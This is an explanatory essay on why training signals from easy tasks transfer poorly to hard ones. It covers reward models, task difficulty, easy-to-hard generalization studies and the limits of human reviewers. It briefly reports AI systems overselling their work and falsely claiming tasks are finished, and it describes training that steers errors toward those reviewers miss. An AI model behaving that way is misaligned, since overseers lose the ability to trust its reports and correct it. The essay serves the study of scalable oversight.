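# Why supervision signals that work on easy tasks stop transferring to hard ones

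## Supervision signals and what makes a task hard

A supervision signal is any information that developers use during training to mark how good an AI model's output is. It may be a label on an example, a person's rating, a preference between two answers, the result of an automatic test, or a numerical reward. Much of what people recognise as an AI assistant comes from such signals. After pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, the model mostly just continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large pre-trained model completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. A version trained further, partly on scored outputs, gives only the name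 and the dates in office.

Supervision signals tend to work well when a task is short and its result can be checked. They often work badly on tasks that are long, complex or hard to judge, and good performance on small tasks is then a poor guide to performance on large ones. To explain why, we have to start with how a score shapes behaviour, because problems can arise at several points in that process.

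### From evaluator to policy

Suppose a company wants a model that writes software. It collects a few thousand short exercises, such as "return the longest word in a sentence", and its engineers write unit tests for each one. A unit test is a small program that runs a candidate solution on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. After training, a customer asks the model for a hospital appointment system, which will take tens of thousands of lines of code.

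The evaluator is the person, program or other AI model that scores outputs, and here it is the test suite. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a program's pass rate as the fraction of an exercise's tests it passes, and the stricter conventional reward as 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) treats running the code as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever a compiler or tests are available. But this reward can still differ from the ground truth, which is whether the program is correct. For example, a longest-word function can pass five tests and still crash on an empty sentence if none of the tests includes one.

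Most tasks have no unit tests. Nobody can write one for a tactful letter, so people compare outputs instead, and because their time is expensive, developers often train a reward model to imitate them. A reward model is an AI model that learns from outputs people have labelled or compared, and then returns a numerical score for any new output. (The general word for an AI model in the evaluator's role is a judge.) In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, people see alternative answers to the same prompt and mark which is better, and the reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

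1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The model can then score text that no person has read, which is its purpose, but it can add its own errors to those of the people it imitates. The software company might use a reward model to score how readable the code is, alongside the tests for correctness.

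The optimiser is the procedure that changes the model to raise its scores. For language models this is often reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the reward on people's preferences, typically through a reward model, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an objective check such as a unit test. In both, researchers call the model being trained the policy. For each prompt x, the policy assigns a probability to every possible output y. The aim of training is to raise the average reward over the prompts in the training set and the outputs the policy produces for them.

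One common method compares attempts at the same exercise. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the model being trained writes 16 programs for each exercise, and tests score each one. The optimiser then computes an "advantage" for each program by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the passing programs more probable and the others less so. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the exercise. One training run in this set-up has 768 updates with 64 exercises each, for a total of 786,432 scored programs. No team of reviewers could read that many carefully, which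 is a large part of why developers rely on automatic evaluators.

The scores are the optimiser's only information about quality. Training raises these scores, which stand in for the quality people want, so researchers call them a proxy reward. Lambert calls the reward signal in human-feedback training "at best a proxy objective", and the description fits test suites too.

Finally, the policy is applied to new tasks, such as the hospital's request, which comes with no test suite and an incomplete list of requirements. Decisions made in the first hour constrain all the later work. This kind of difference between a model's training cases and the cases it handles later is called a distribution shift. The model's behavior under the shift depends on what it learned from the exercises and from its earlier training, and the company can't determine that behavior from the exercise scores alone.

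### Four senses of "hard"

The hospital system is harder than the exercises, but that statement runs together several properties that need not go with one another.

A task is hard to solve when the model rarely produces a correct output. It is hard to check when evaluators often cannot tell a correct output from an incorrect one. It is long when it takes many steps before anyone knows the result. The number of steps is the task's horizon. It lacks clear criteria when nobody can state precisely what counts as a good output, so competent people may disagree over a particular case.

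A formal proof separates the first two properties. Finding one may take mathematicians decades, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a program can check it line by line and accept or reject it without any insight. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. Chess shows that a long task can still be easy to check. A game can run to a hundred moves that a spectator does not understand, yet the spectator can see who won. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made this point in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

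| Task | Hard to solve | Hard to check | Long | Clear criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding exercise with thorough tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Formal proof of a deep theorem | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
| Beating a strong chess player | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saying whether a photograph shows a bus | No | No | No | No |
| Short encryption routine with no exploitable flaw | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
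| Appointment system for a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

Of the cases in the table, people most often forget the encryption routine. The routine may fit on one screen, and its criterion is definite, since an attacker either can break it or can't. Checking it is still very difficult because the evaluator has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

Leike argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation. A buyer can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and spectators can recognise an athlete they could never match. Leike grants exceptions. For example, signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a given scribble is one's signature. Reading a large code base takes less work than writing it, but subtle bugs often survive review, so the easier evaluation often misses what matters. How hard a task is to check also depends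 on what help the evaluator has. A reviewer who could never have found a bug unaided may confirm it in a minute once somebody points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. Scalable oversight methods try to use such differences to keep supervision reliable when the supervisor can't judge the work alone.

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) rejects the idea that all tasks fall on a single scale, from those people can do, to those they can only evaluate, to those they can neither do nor evaluate. It suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as research on making advanced AI safe, and that people may be better at evaluating cryptographic protocols simply because many more people have worked on them for longer. If so, the tasks that lack a trustworthy signal are not always the most difficult ones, and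 a model could learn from very difficult tasks under a very good signal.

The four properties tend to occur together in real work, so evidence about any one of them is easy to misread. The essay *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that long software projects contain a larger share of hard-to-evaluate work than short ones, and that this work rarely gets into benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, because benchmark designers need tasks they can grade. The long tasks in a benchmark are therefore easier to check than long tasks usually are. Good results on them show that a model can handle long tasks, but give little evidence of how it handles work that nobody can readily check.

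### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The terms "crisp" and "fuzzy", from Leike's later writing, have become common shorthand for part of what makes a task hard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, meaning that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks these criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Judging what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and so, perhaps surprisingly, is naming the objects in a photograph.

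The photograph shows that a fuzzy task can still have a good supervision signal. Hardly anyone can write down what makes something a bus, but people recognise buses, and their labels are good enough to train on. Bowkis and colleagues count much ordinary writing as easy to supervise in the same way. They are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter more than independent errors, which largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, so that a reward model can still recover what the raters were aiming at. If most raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose, averaging doesn't remove it, and the reward model can't distinguish it from a standard of quality.

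Papers define "fuzzy" differently. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate for any reason, including an unclear goal or difficulty confirming that a clear goal was met. The encryption routine would be fuzzy by that definition. Bowkis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, and the routine fits neither end of their spectrum neatly because it has a definite criterion that people cannot easily apply. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing causes, since a missing criterion and a criterion that evaluators cannot apply need different fixes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a related scheme that sorts research by the question its evaluators ask. In "number-go-up" work, they ask only whether a quantitative metric improved. Normal science requires more judgement, and evaluators of conceptual research have little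 besides argument to go on.

A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) disputes the idea that large programs are crisp tasks because they either run or don't. The reader points out that a model writing a new code base makes dozens of fuzzy choices, such as how to structure the code so that others can follow it. In the hospital system, a test can confirm that a booking appears in the calendar, but whether the next team of engineers will be able to change the calendar safely is a matter of judgement. That judgement depends on the whole program, so a reviewer can't make it by inspecting a single component.

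### Two ways to fail

Two different training failures could leave the customer with the same broken hospital system. The company may have trained its model on large programs as well as exercises, using a signal that didn't work on large programs. Or it may have trained the model only on exercises, with a sound signal, and what the model learned didn't carry over to large programs.

A signal can fail on hard tasks by being wrong. The tests for a large program, such as a hospital's scheduling system, cover a small part of what can happen in use, so a system that loses an appointment whenever two clerks save at the same moment may pass them all. Each time it does, training makes similar programs more likely. Human reviewers who miss the flaw and approve the program have the same effect. A signal can also fail by being uninformative. If no attempt at the system passes every test, every attempt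 gets a reward of zero. These rewards are accurate, but the model cannot learn from them because they do not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

Learning can fail to carry over to hard tasks even when every score was right. Some of these failures are gaps in skill, because no exercise required the model to divide a program into parts or go back on an early decision. In others, the model has learned a rule that matches the intended one on every exercise but differs from it on later tasks. For example, "satisfy the examples in the request" and "do what the user needs" give the same code when the examples cover everything the user needs. The examples usually do so in the exercises, but they will not cover everything a hospital needs.

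AI safety researchers name two failures that partly overlap with these. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define goal misspecification as a failure in which the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended, and goal misgeneralization as one in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but extends wrongly to new data. The overlap is only partial because an uninformative signal need not misspecify anything, and a model that cannot organise a large program may have had too little practice rather than learned a wrong goal.

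The boundary can also blur, because a small flaw in the tests may do no visible harm on exercises, where the easiest way to pass is to write correct code, and still teach the model a habit that does damage on larger work. But the distinction matters for deciding what to do next. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe two approaches to weak supervision. One is to strengthen the signal until the supervisor can keep up with the model, which is the aim of scalable oversight. The other is to get the model to generalize correctly from the imperfect labels it has. They recommend mixing the two freely. They also propose supervising models on difficult work that people can evaluate well and relying on transfer to a neighbouring field, which requires transfer between subjects rather than from easy tasks to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues see the same two routes for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, but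 warn that if nobody can evaluate a task's outputs, nobody can directly confirm that the model has generalized to it.

### Why the gap matters for alignment

Much current work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on people reading what models produce and noticing when something is off. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, describes this as working "on easy mode". Once models act in ways that people no longer understand on many tasks, improving them would feel like trying to raise a score on a test that one cannot see or fully trust. Some users already encounter milder problems. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from experience that AI systems oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

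The concern becomes more pressing if developers hand alignment research to AI systems, as several have proposed. A central product of that research would be an estimate of whether the next, more capable model is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an especially bad case of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because researchers cannot put the model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They must instead infer its behaviour from indirect evidence and combine many findings that may share the same mistaken assumption. Leike is more hopeful, arguing that much alignment research already has measurable outcomes and that decisions of pure research taste take up a small part of the working day. That is a fair point about how researchers spend their time, but it tells us little about where an undetected error would do the most harm. In most fields, a failed experiment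 sooner or later exposes a bad judgement and somebody corrects it. If a dangerous model is wrongly judged safe, the correction may come only after people have started using it.

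## How far training on easy problems improves results on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization means improvement on hard tasks after training with supervision on easy tasks only. It is simplest to measure when the hard problems have known answers. Researchers can then train a model on easy problems alone and mark its work on the hard ones against those answers, so a poor result can't be due to marking errors.

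The first large studies, in 2024, found that most of the benefit of training on easy problems carried over to hard ones. Later studies found much less transfer, and some of the newest studies found that the difficulty of the training problems hardly matters. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies define difficulty and what they train with.

### Scoring the transfer

A score on hard problems does not by itself show what the easy training contributed, because the model may have solved many of them already. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compare three versions of a model on the same hard test questions: one with no training examples, one with easy examples and one with hard examples. They define Supervision Gap Recovered as

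(easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained).

Suppose the untrained model gets 60 per cent of the hard questions right, the hard-trained model 80 per cent and the easy-trained model 76 per cent. The ratio is 16/20, or 0.8, so easy examples gave four fifths of the benefit of hard ones. A value of 1 means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones, and a negative value means that they did harm. (A similar ratio, Performance Gap Recovered, uses a weaker supervisor's score as its baseline.)

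The ratio can be misleading in two ways. If training on easy problems and training on hard ones both raise a model's accuracy on hard questions from 10 to 12 per cent, the ratio is 1, but the model still gets 88 per cent of the hard questions wrong. And when training on hard problems adds little, the denominator is so small that a handful of test questions can move the ratio from 0 to 1 or higher.

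### The encouraging results of 2024

Hase and colleagues mostly used the base version of Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, with no training beyond pre-training. They tested it on four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (part of the MMLU benchmark), yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). Their main method was in-context learning, which meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt before the test question, without changing the model's weights. They separated easy questions from hard ones by school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, length, and the number of reasoning steps. In GSM8K, for instance, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven.

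Recovery was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. It stayed in that range on three of the four question sets when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. On the college questions, it was close to 100 per cent for Llama-2 models of three sizes.

These figures are uncertain. With questions split by grade, the estimate was 0.96 ± 0.10 for school science, 0.97 ± 0.59 for college questions, and 0.72 ± 0.93 for trivia, which ranges from below zero to above 1.6. Only the science estimate is precise, and the model had little room to improve on those questions. Over the whole ARC set, it scored about 86 per cent with no examples and 92 per cent with ten.

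Recovery also shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. When the researchers tested on college questions, recovery was 74 per cent with examples from eighth-grade science and still a substantial 57 per cent with third-grade examples.

People make more labelling mistakes on hard questions, so Hase and colleagues corrupted the training labels, giving the hard set twice the error rate of the easy one. Once 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on college questions after training on high-school questions than after training on college ones. So when supervision is weak, easier questions with more accurate labels can be better training data than the hard questions themselves.

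Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples elicit knowledge it acquired in pre-training, and that easy and hard examples do this about equally well. To check whether the examples merely showed the model the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Scores still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format can't be the whole explanation.

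Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, chose a task on which recall helps less, the MATH benchmark of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. They trained Llemma, an open model specialised in mathematics, in versions with 7 and 34 billion weights, on levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard. They also separated the generator, which writes solutions, from the evaluator, here a reward model, which scores them.

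The generators were first trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. On a test set covering all five levels, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 per cent after training on every level and 32.2 per cent after training on the easy levels alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.4 and 30.0 per cent. These scores combine easy and hard problems. On levels 4 and 5 alone, the smaller model scored 14.9 per cent after easy training, 13.7 per cent after training on every level and 15.3 per cent after training on hard problems only. Leaving out the hard solutions made little difference to its score on these levels, mainly because training on them helped so little.

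The results for evaluators were more encouraging. In majority voting, a generator writes many solutions and the most common final answer wins. Weighted voting counts each solution's vote in proportion to the evaluator's score. In one level 5 problem, a robot crosses a hallway in 90 seconds and needs 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The wrong answer, 36 metres, beat the right answer, 10 metres, by 139 votes to 99 because many solutions mixed up the units. The evaluator was trained only on easy problems, but it scored those solutions so low that the right answer won the weighted vote by 23.7 to 11.3.

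Weighted voting beat majority voting by more on the hard levels than on the easy ones, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that evaluators carry over better than generators. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter generator and its evaluator reached 52.5 per cent over all levels, compared with 46.0 per cent for majority voting over 256 solutions. However, the evaluators in these voting comparisons were trained on easy problems, so the results show that such an evaluator is still useful on hard problems, but not how much better one trained on hard problems would be.

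The same pattern held in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 programs for each interview-level problem, and its choice passed every test on 10.7 per cent of problems, compared with 3.3 per cent for a single attempt. At least one of the 16 programs was correct on 18.3 per cent of problems, which is the most any evaluator could achieve by choosing among them.

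Sun and colleagues then used the evaluator trained on easy problems to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in per cent, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Of the two sets of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath, MetaMath has the better solutions.

| Training | PRM800K, levels 1–3 | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, levels 1–3 | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
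|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| Then PPO on easy problems, with known answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| Then PPO on all problems, with known answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 50.8 | 13.4 |
| Then PPO on all problems, with known answers for easy ones and the evaluator's scores | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The last row shows the paper's main success. Its overall score with MetaMath was 34.0 per cent, above the previous best of 33.0 from a model trained with supervision at every level. But nearly all of the gain came on easy problems. Levels 4 and 5 make up a little over half of the 500 test problems, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent on those levels amounts to about three problems.

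Rewarding the model for correct answers to hard problems made it worse at them, probably because correct attempts were so rare that the reward carried little information. The evaluator could still reward sound steps, but its scores did not help under every algorithm. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, adding the hard problems cut accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent.

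### Letting models define difficulty

Both of these studies judged difficulty mainly by what people consider hard. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated it from AI models' results instead. They collected models' right and wrong answers on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each benchmark. They analysed these answers with item response theory, which examiners use to put questions and candidates on a common scale.

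They used its simplest version, the Rasch model. If model j has ability θ_j and question i has difficulty β_i, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with ability minus difficulty in place of the gap between two scores. The researchers chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers together. They also tried versions with extra terms, such as one for lucky guesses, but these could give odd results. One version placed questions that no model had answered in the middle of the scale.

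The ranking of questions by difficulty barely changed when only a quarter of the models were used to estimate it. Two newer models not used in the estimates also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

Kordi and colleagues then cut each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They took seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned each on one bin at a time. After each run, they tested the model on the other nine bins and compared its scores with its scores before fine-tuning.

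Training helped most on the difficulty bins next to the one used for training, and the benefit faded with distance in both directions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse from the middle of the scale upwards. On bins far from the training bin, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions lowered scores on the easy ones. Scores on school science questions barely changed in any bin. Transfer on the arithmetic problems was moderate for Qwen models but almost absent for Llama models.

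These results are less encouraging than those of 2024, but they measure something slightly different. Kordi and colleagues report the change from the untrained model, which is only the numerator of Supervision Gap Recovered. A model that gains nothing on hard questions from training on easy ones might have gained nothing from training on hard ones either, as the flat results on school science suggest.

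Fine-tuning can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. On MATH, training on the benchmark's own solutions made every model considerably worse, so the researchers had to use correct solutions written by the models instead. Some of the scores below the untrained level may therefore reflect a mismatch between the training text and the way the model usually solves problems. That mismatch wouldn't explain the study's strongest evidence, which is that the benefit of training shrinks steadily as the difficulty gap between training and test problems grows.

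### Hard for people, easy for models

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weaker than 0.3, on a scale where 1 means both measures rank problems in the same order and 0 means no relation. The clearest exceptions were answer length on MATH, at 0.56, and reasoning steps on GSM8K, at 0.49. Neither measure correlated as strongly on other datasets. For example, the correlation for reasoning steps on MATH was −0.08.

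A question's school grade mostly reflects when the subject enters the curriculum, which matters little to a model trained on textbooks for every grade. A college question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest bin, while a third-grade question about a ball rolling along the ground was in the hardest, and two models with about 70 billion weights got it wrong. The third-grade question asks what happens when a force pushes the ball in the direction it is already moving. Answering that the ball speeds up takes no advanced knowledge, but one of the wrong options, that the ball keeps its speed and direction, resembles a familiar law of physics.

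Part of the mismatch may arise because the MATH questions in this study were all level 5, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. Wrong answer keys explain little of the mismatch, since the researchers found five faulty questions in the hardest GSM8K bin, less than 4 per cent of the questions in that bin.

If human and model difficulty barely agree, "easy" questions chosen by school grade include many that are hard for models, and the "hard" test questions include many that are easy for them. Some of the transfer that Hase and colleagues measured may then have been between questions of similar difficulty for the model. Their human measures did capture some of the difficulty for models, since accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of them. They also reported high recovery with a measure based on the errors of smaller models. But accuracy could fall in this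 way even if the easy and hard sets overlapped a great deal in difficulty for the model.

For oversight, though, difficulty for humans is arguably the right measure. The practical worry is that people can label some questions and not others. If training on the questions they can label improves answers to the rest, it doesn't matter that the model found both sets about equally hard. But the low correlation between human and model difficulty limits how far the 2024 results generalize. They give good reason to expect transfer to questions that are hard for people and manageable for models, and much less reason to expect it where both struggle.

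### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Kordi and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. In October 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, using reinforcement learning that rewarded models for correct final answers to mathematics problems. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule to proof from first principles. They then trained separate versions of two Qwen models, each on a single level. The table shows accuracy on level 5 test problems, in per cent.

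| Trained on | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 1 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 2 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| Level 3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Level 4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Level 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easier data fail to generalize to harder problems. The larger model's results fit this conclusion, since training on any of the first three levels gave it no gain on level 5. But the conclusion is too strong for the smaller model, which improved by 10 points after training on level 1 and by 22.5 after training on level 3. Its Supervision Gap Recovered comes to 0.4 for level 1, 0.5 for level 2 and 0.9 for level 3, so the benefit again shrinks as the difference in difficulty between training and test problems grows.

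For the larger model, the ratio is close to meaningless. Scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 test problems per level, so level 5 training beat no training by only one problem. The researchers also picked the best version of each trained model by its score on the same test set, which tends to inflate the scores of all the trained models. The broad pattern, that harder training problems gave better results overall, is more believable than any single figure.

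*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that difficulty had almost no effect in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solution and a teacher model grades every token (a word or piece of a word). The method never uses the correct answer. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the reward is about +0.7 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −1.4.

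Li and colleagues built three sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: those the teacher had solved in all four attempts, those it had never solved, and a random selection. Students trained on the three sets ended with nearly the same accuracy. Even training only on grade-school word problems, or only on the hardest part of an advanced collection, kept more than 80 per cent of the gain from the usual mixture. Sorting problems by the student's own success also made little difference. One student averaged 41.4 per cent over six benchmarks whether it trained on problems it always solved, problems it never solved, or everything.

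After training on single problems, the students also did better on tests that chain several together, so that one answer feeds into the next. But the gain depended on which teacher was paired with which student. A teacher built from the same original model as its student brought the student close to the teacher's own level, while a stronger teacher built from a different model gave one student almost no gain on the chained problems.

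### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Main measure of difficulty | Model before training | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People's ratings and features of the question | Base model in the main tests | A few correct answers |
| Sun and colleagues | The benchmark's own levels | Base model specialised in mathematics | Worked solutions, then a reward model |
| Kordi and colleagues | Results of thousands of models | Trained to follow instructions | Correct answers |
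| Chen and colleagues | One AI model's ratings | Trained to follow instructions | Checks of the final answer |
| Li and colleagues | Success rate of the teacher or student | Already trained to reason at length | A teacher's token probabilities |

The size of the gap between training and test difficulty explains some of the conflict. Hase and colleagues saw recovery drop when the training examples went from eighth-grade to third-grade level, Kordi and colleagues saw gains concentrated in neighbouring difficulty bins, and Chen and colleagues' smaller model gained more on level 5 the closer its training came to that level. A study that splits its questions into two or three groups will mostly measure transfer across small gaps, which tends to succeed.

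Difficulty is also easy to confuse with subject matter. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on problems progressively less similar in meaning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. If a benchmark's hard questions also cover different topics from its easy ones, some of the apparent failure to handle difficulty is ordinary distribution shift.

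Only the questions were easy in the distillation experiment, which seems to be the strongest counterexample. The teacher was a more capable model, and its preferences at every token also reflected how it works through hard problems. A label on an easy question records only the right answer, so the student has to find a method itself. Distillation therefore shows that easy questions can provide a rich training signal when a better model supplies it, but this doesn't help train a model beyond the best available teacher.

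The most important difference may be how much unused ability the models had before training. Base models often have abilities that don't appear without the right prompt. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems with no examples and 56.2 per cent with eight, which are too few to teach a model arithmetic. Training such a model on easy examples can bring out ability that also helps on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, so those models were probably already using much of that ability. Further training would then have had to teach them more new skills, which depends more on what the examples contain. This explanation is plausible but not settled. Hase and colleagues also tested other models, including a version of Llama-2-70b trained with human feedback, and report that their findings held across model families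 and sizes. Kordi and colleagues tested only models that already followed instructions, so their results include no comparison with base models.

Training can teach models things that pre-training did not. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that language models handle badly, including Sudoku and a small Rubik's Cube. They set the cube's difficulty by the number of turns used to scramble it, so neither people nor models had to judge what was hard. Tiny neural networks first learned each puzzle by trial and error. A 3-billion-parameter language model then imitated their moves and practised with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on Sudoku rose from zero to 0.29 after imitation and to 0.97 after practice. This took a large supply of expert moves followed by many rounds of scored play, far more than a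 few solved examples in a prompt.

Apparent transfer can also come from memory. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the test questions and answers during pre-training. If so, a few easy examples may have prompted a model to recall the answer to a hard question, and its score would look the same as if it had generalized. Testing on questions written after a model's training data ends would remove this doubt, but someone would still have to establish the answers, so the test would leave out problems that people can't yet solve or check.

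## Human judgement when the work is hard to check

The experiments on easy-to-hard transfer all relied on an answer key. Much of the work people want from AI doesn't have one, so developers rely on people's judgement of the output. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. According to the evaluator-limit account, supervision fails on hard tasks like this because people approve more bad work as the work gets harder to check, and training on their approvals makes the model produce more bad work.

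### What an approval is worth

Suppose a company's reviewers check programs written by a model, and approve 95 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. On easy exercises, half of the model's programs are correct. Out of 1,000 programs, the reviewers approve 475 of the 500 correct ones and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so 95 per cent of the approved programs are correct.

On a hard task, only 100 of the 1,000 programs are correct. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, approve 95 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so the share of approved programs that are correct drops to 68 per cent. If the errors are also harder to spot, and 30 per cent of wrong programs get through, the reviewers approve 270 wrong programs along with the 95 correct ones, and the share falls to 26 per cent.

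In general, if a share p of outputs is correct, and evaluators approve a share t of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, the correct share of approved outputs is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The table gives this share, in per cent, with t fixed at 95 per cent.

| | Half of outputs correct | One in ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators approve 5 per cent of wrong outputs | 95 | 68 |
| Evaluators approve 30 per cent of wrong outputs | 76 | 26 |

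Most of the approved work is still correct if only one of these changes happens, but most of it is wrong if both do. The rarity of correct work is easier to overlook because the reviewers themselves haven't changed. A company that tested them on easy exercises would find them right 95 per cent of the time and would have no warning that their approval is less reliable on harder work.

The damage depends on how the company uses the approvals. If it fine-tunes the model to imitate approved programs, in the worst case about three quarters of the training examples are wrong. Reinforcement learning can be less affected, because it compares outputs with one another. If each approval gives a reward of 1, correct programs receive 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.30. Training therefore still favours correct programs, but only if chance determines which 30 per cent of the wrong programs are approved.

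### Luck and blind spots

Some rating errors are random. A reviewer who is tired or clicks the wrong button may pass a fault that another reviewer would have caught. If each reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing a given wrong program, a majority of 11 reviewers passes it about 8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 less than 3 per cent. Training on many examples similarly averages out random errors. Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when random labels outnumber correct ones by twenty to one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

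Adding reviewers does not correct systematic errors that they all share. Suppose the reviewers reject every program that crashes immediately and approve every program that fails only in some rare case, and that these rare-case failures make up 30 per cent of the wrong programs. The overall approval rate for wrong programs is still 30 per cent, but 21 reviewers who all judge this way make the same mistakes as one. The rare-case failures also receive a reward of 1 every time, slightly more than the average of 0.95 for correct programs. Training therefore does not favour correct programs, and if the flawed ones are easier to write, the model will find them far more often.

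Training also changes how well the reviewers appear to do. Suppose that out of 100 wrong programs, 70 crash and 30 fail only in rare cases. Reviewers who catch the crashes but miss the rare-case failures pass 30 per cent. If training then reduces the crashes to 20 for every 30 rare-case failures, the same reviewers pass 60 per cent of wrong programs, though they are no less careful. The code may even have improved, but any remaining fault is much more likely to be one they can't see. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI-generated research, where training for human approval would concentrate mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

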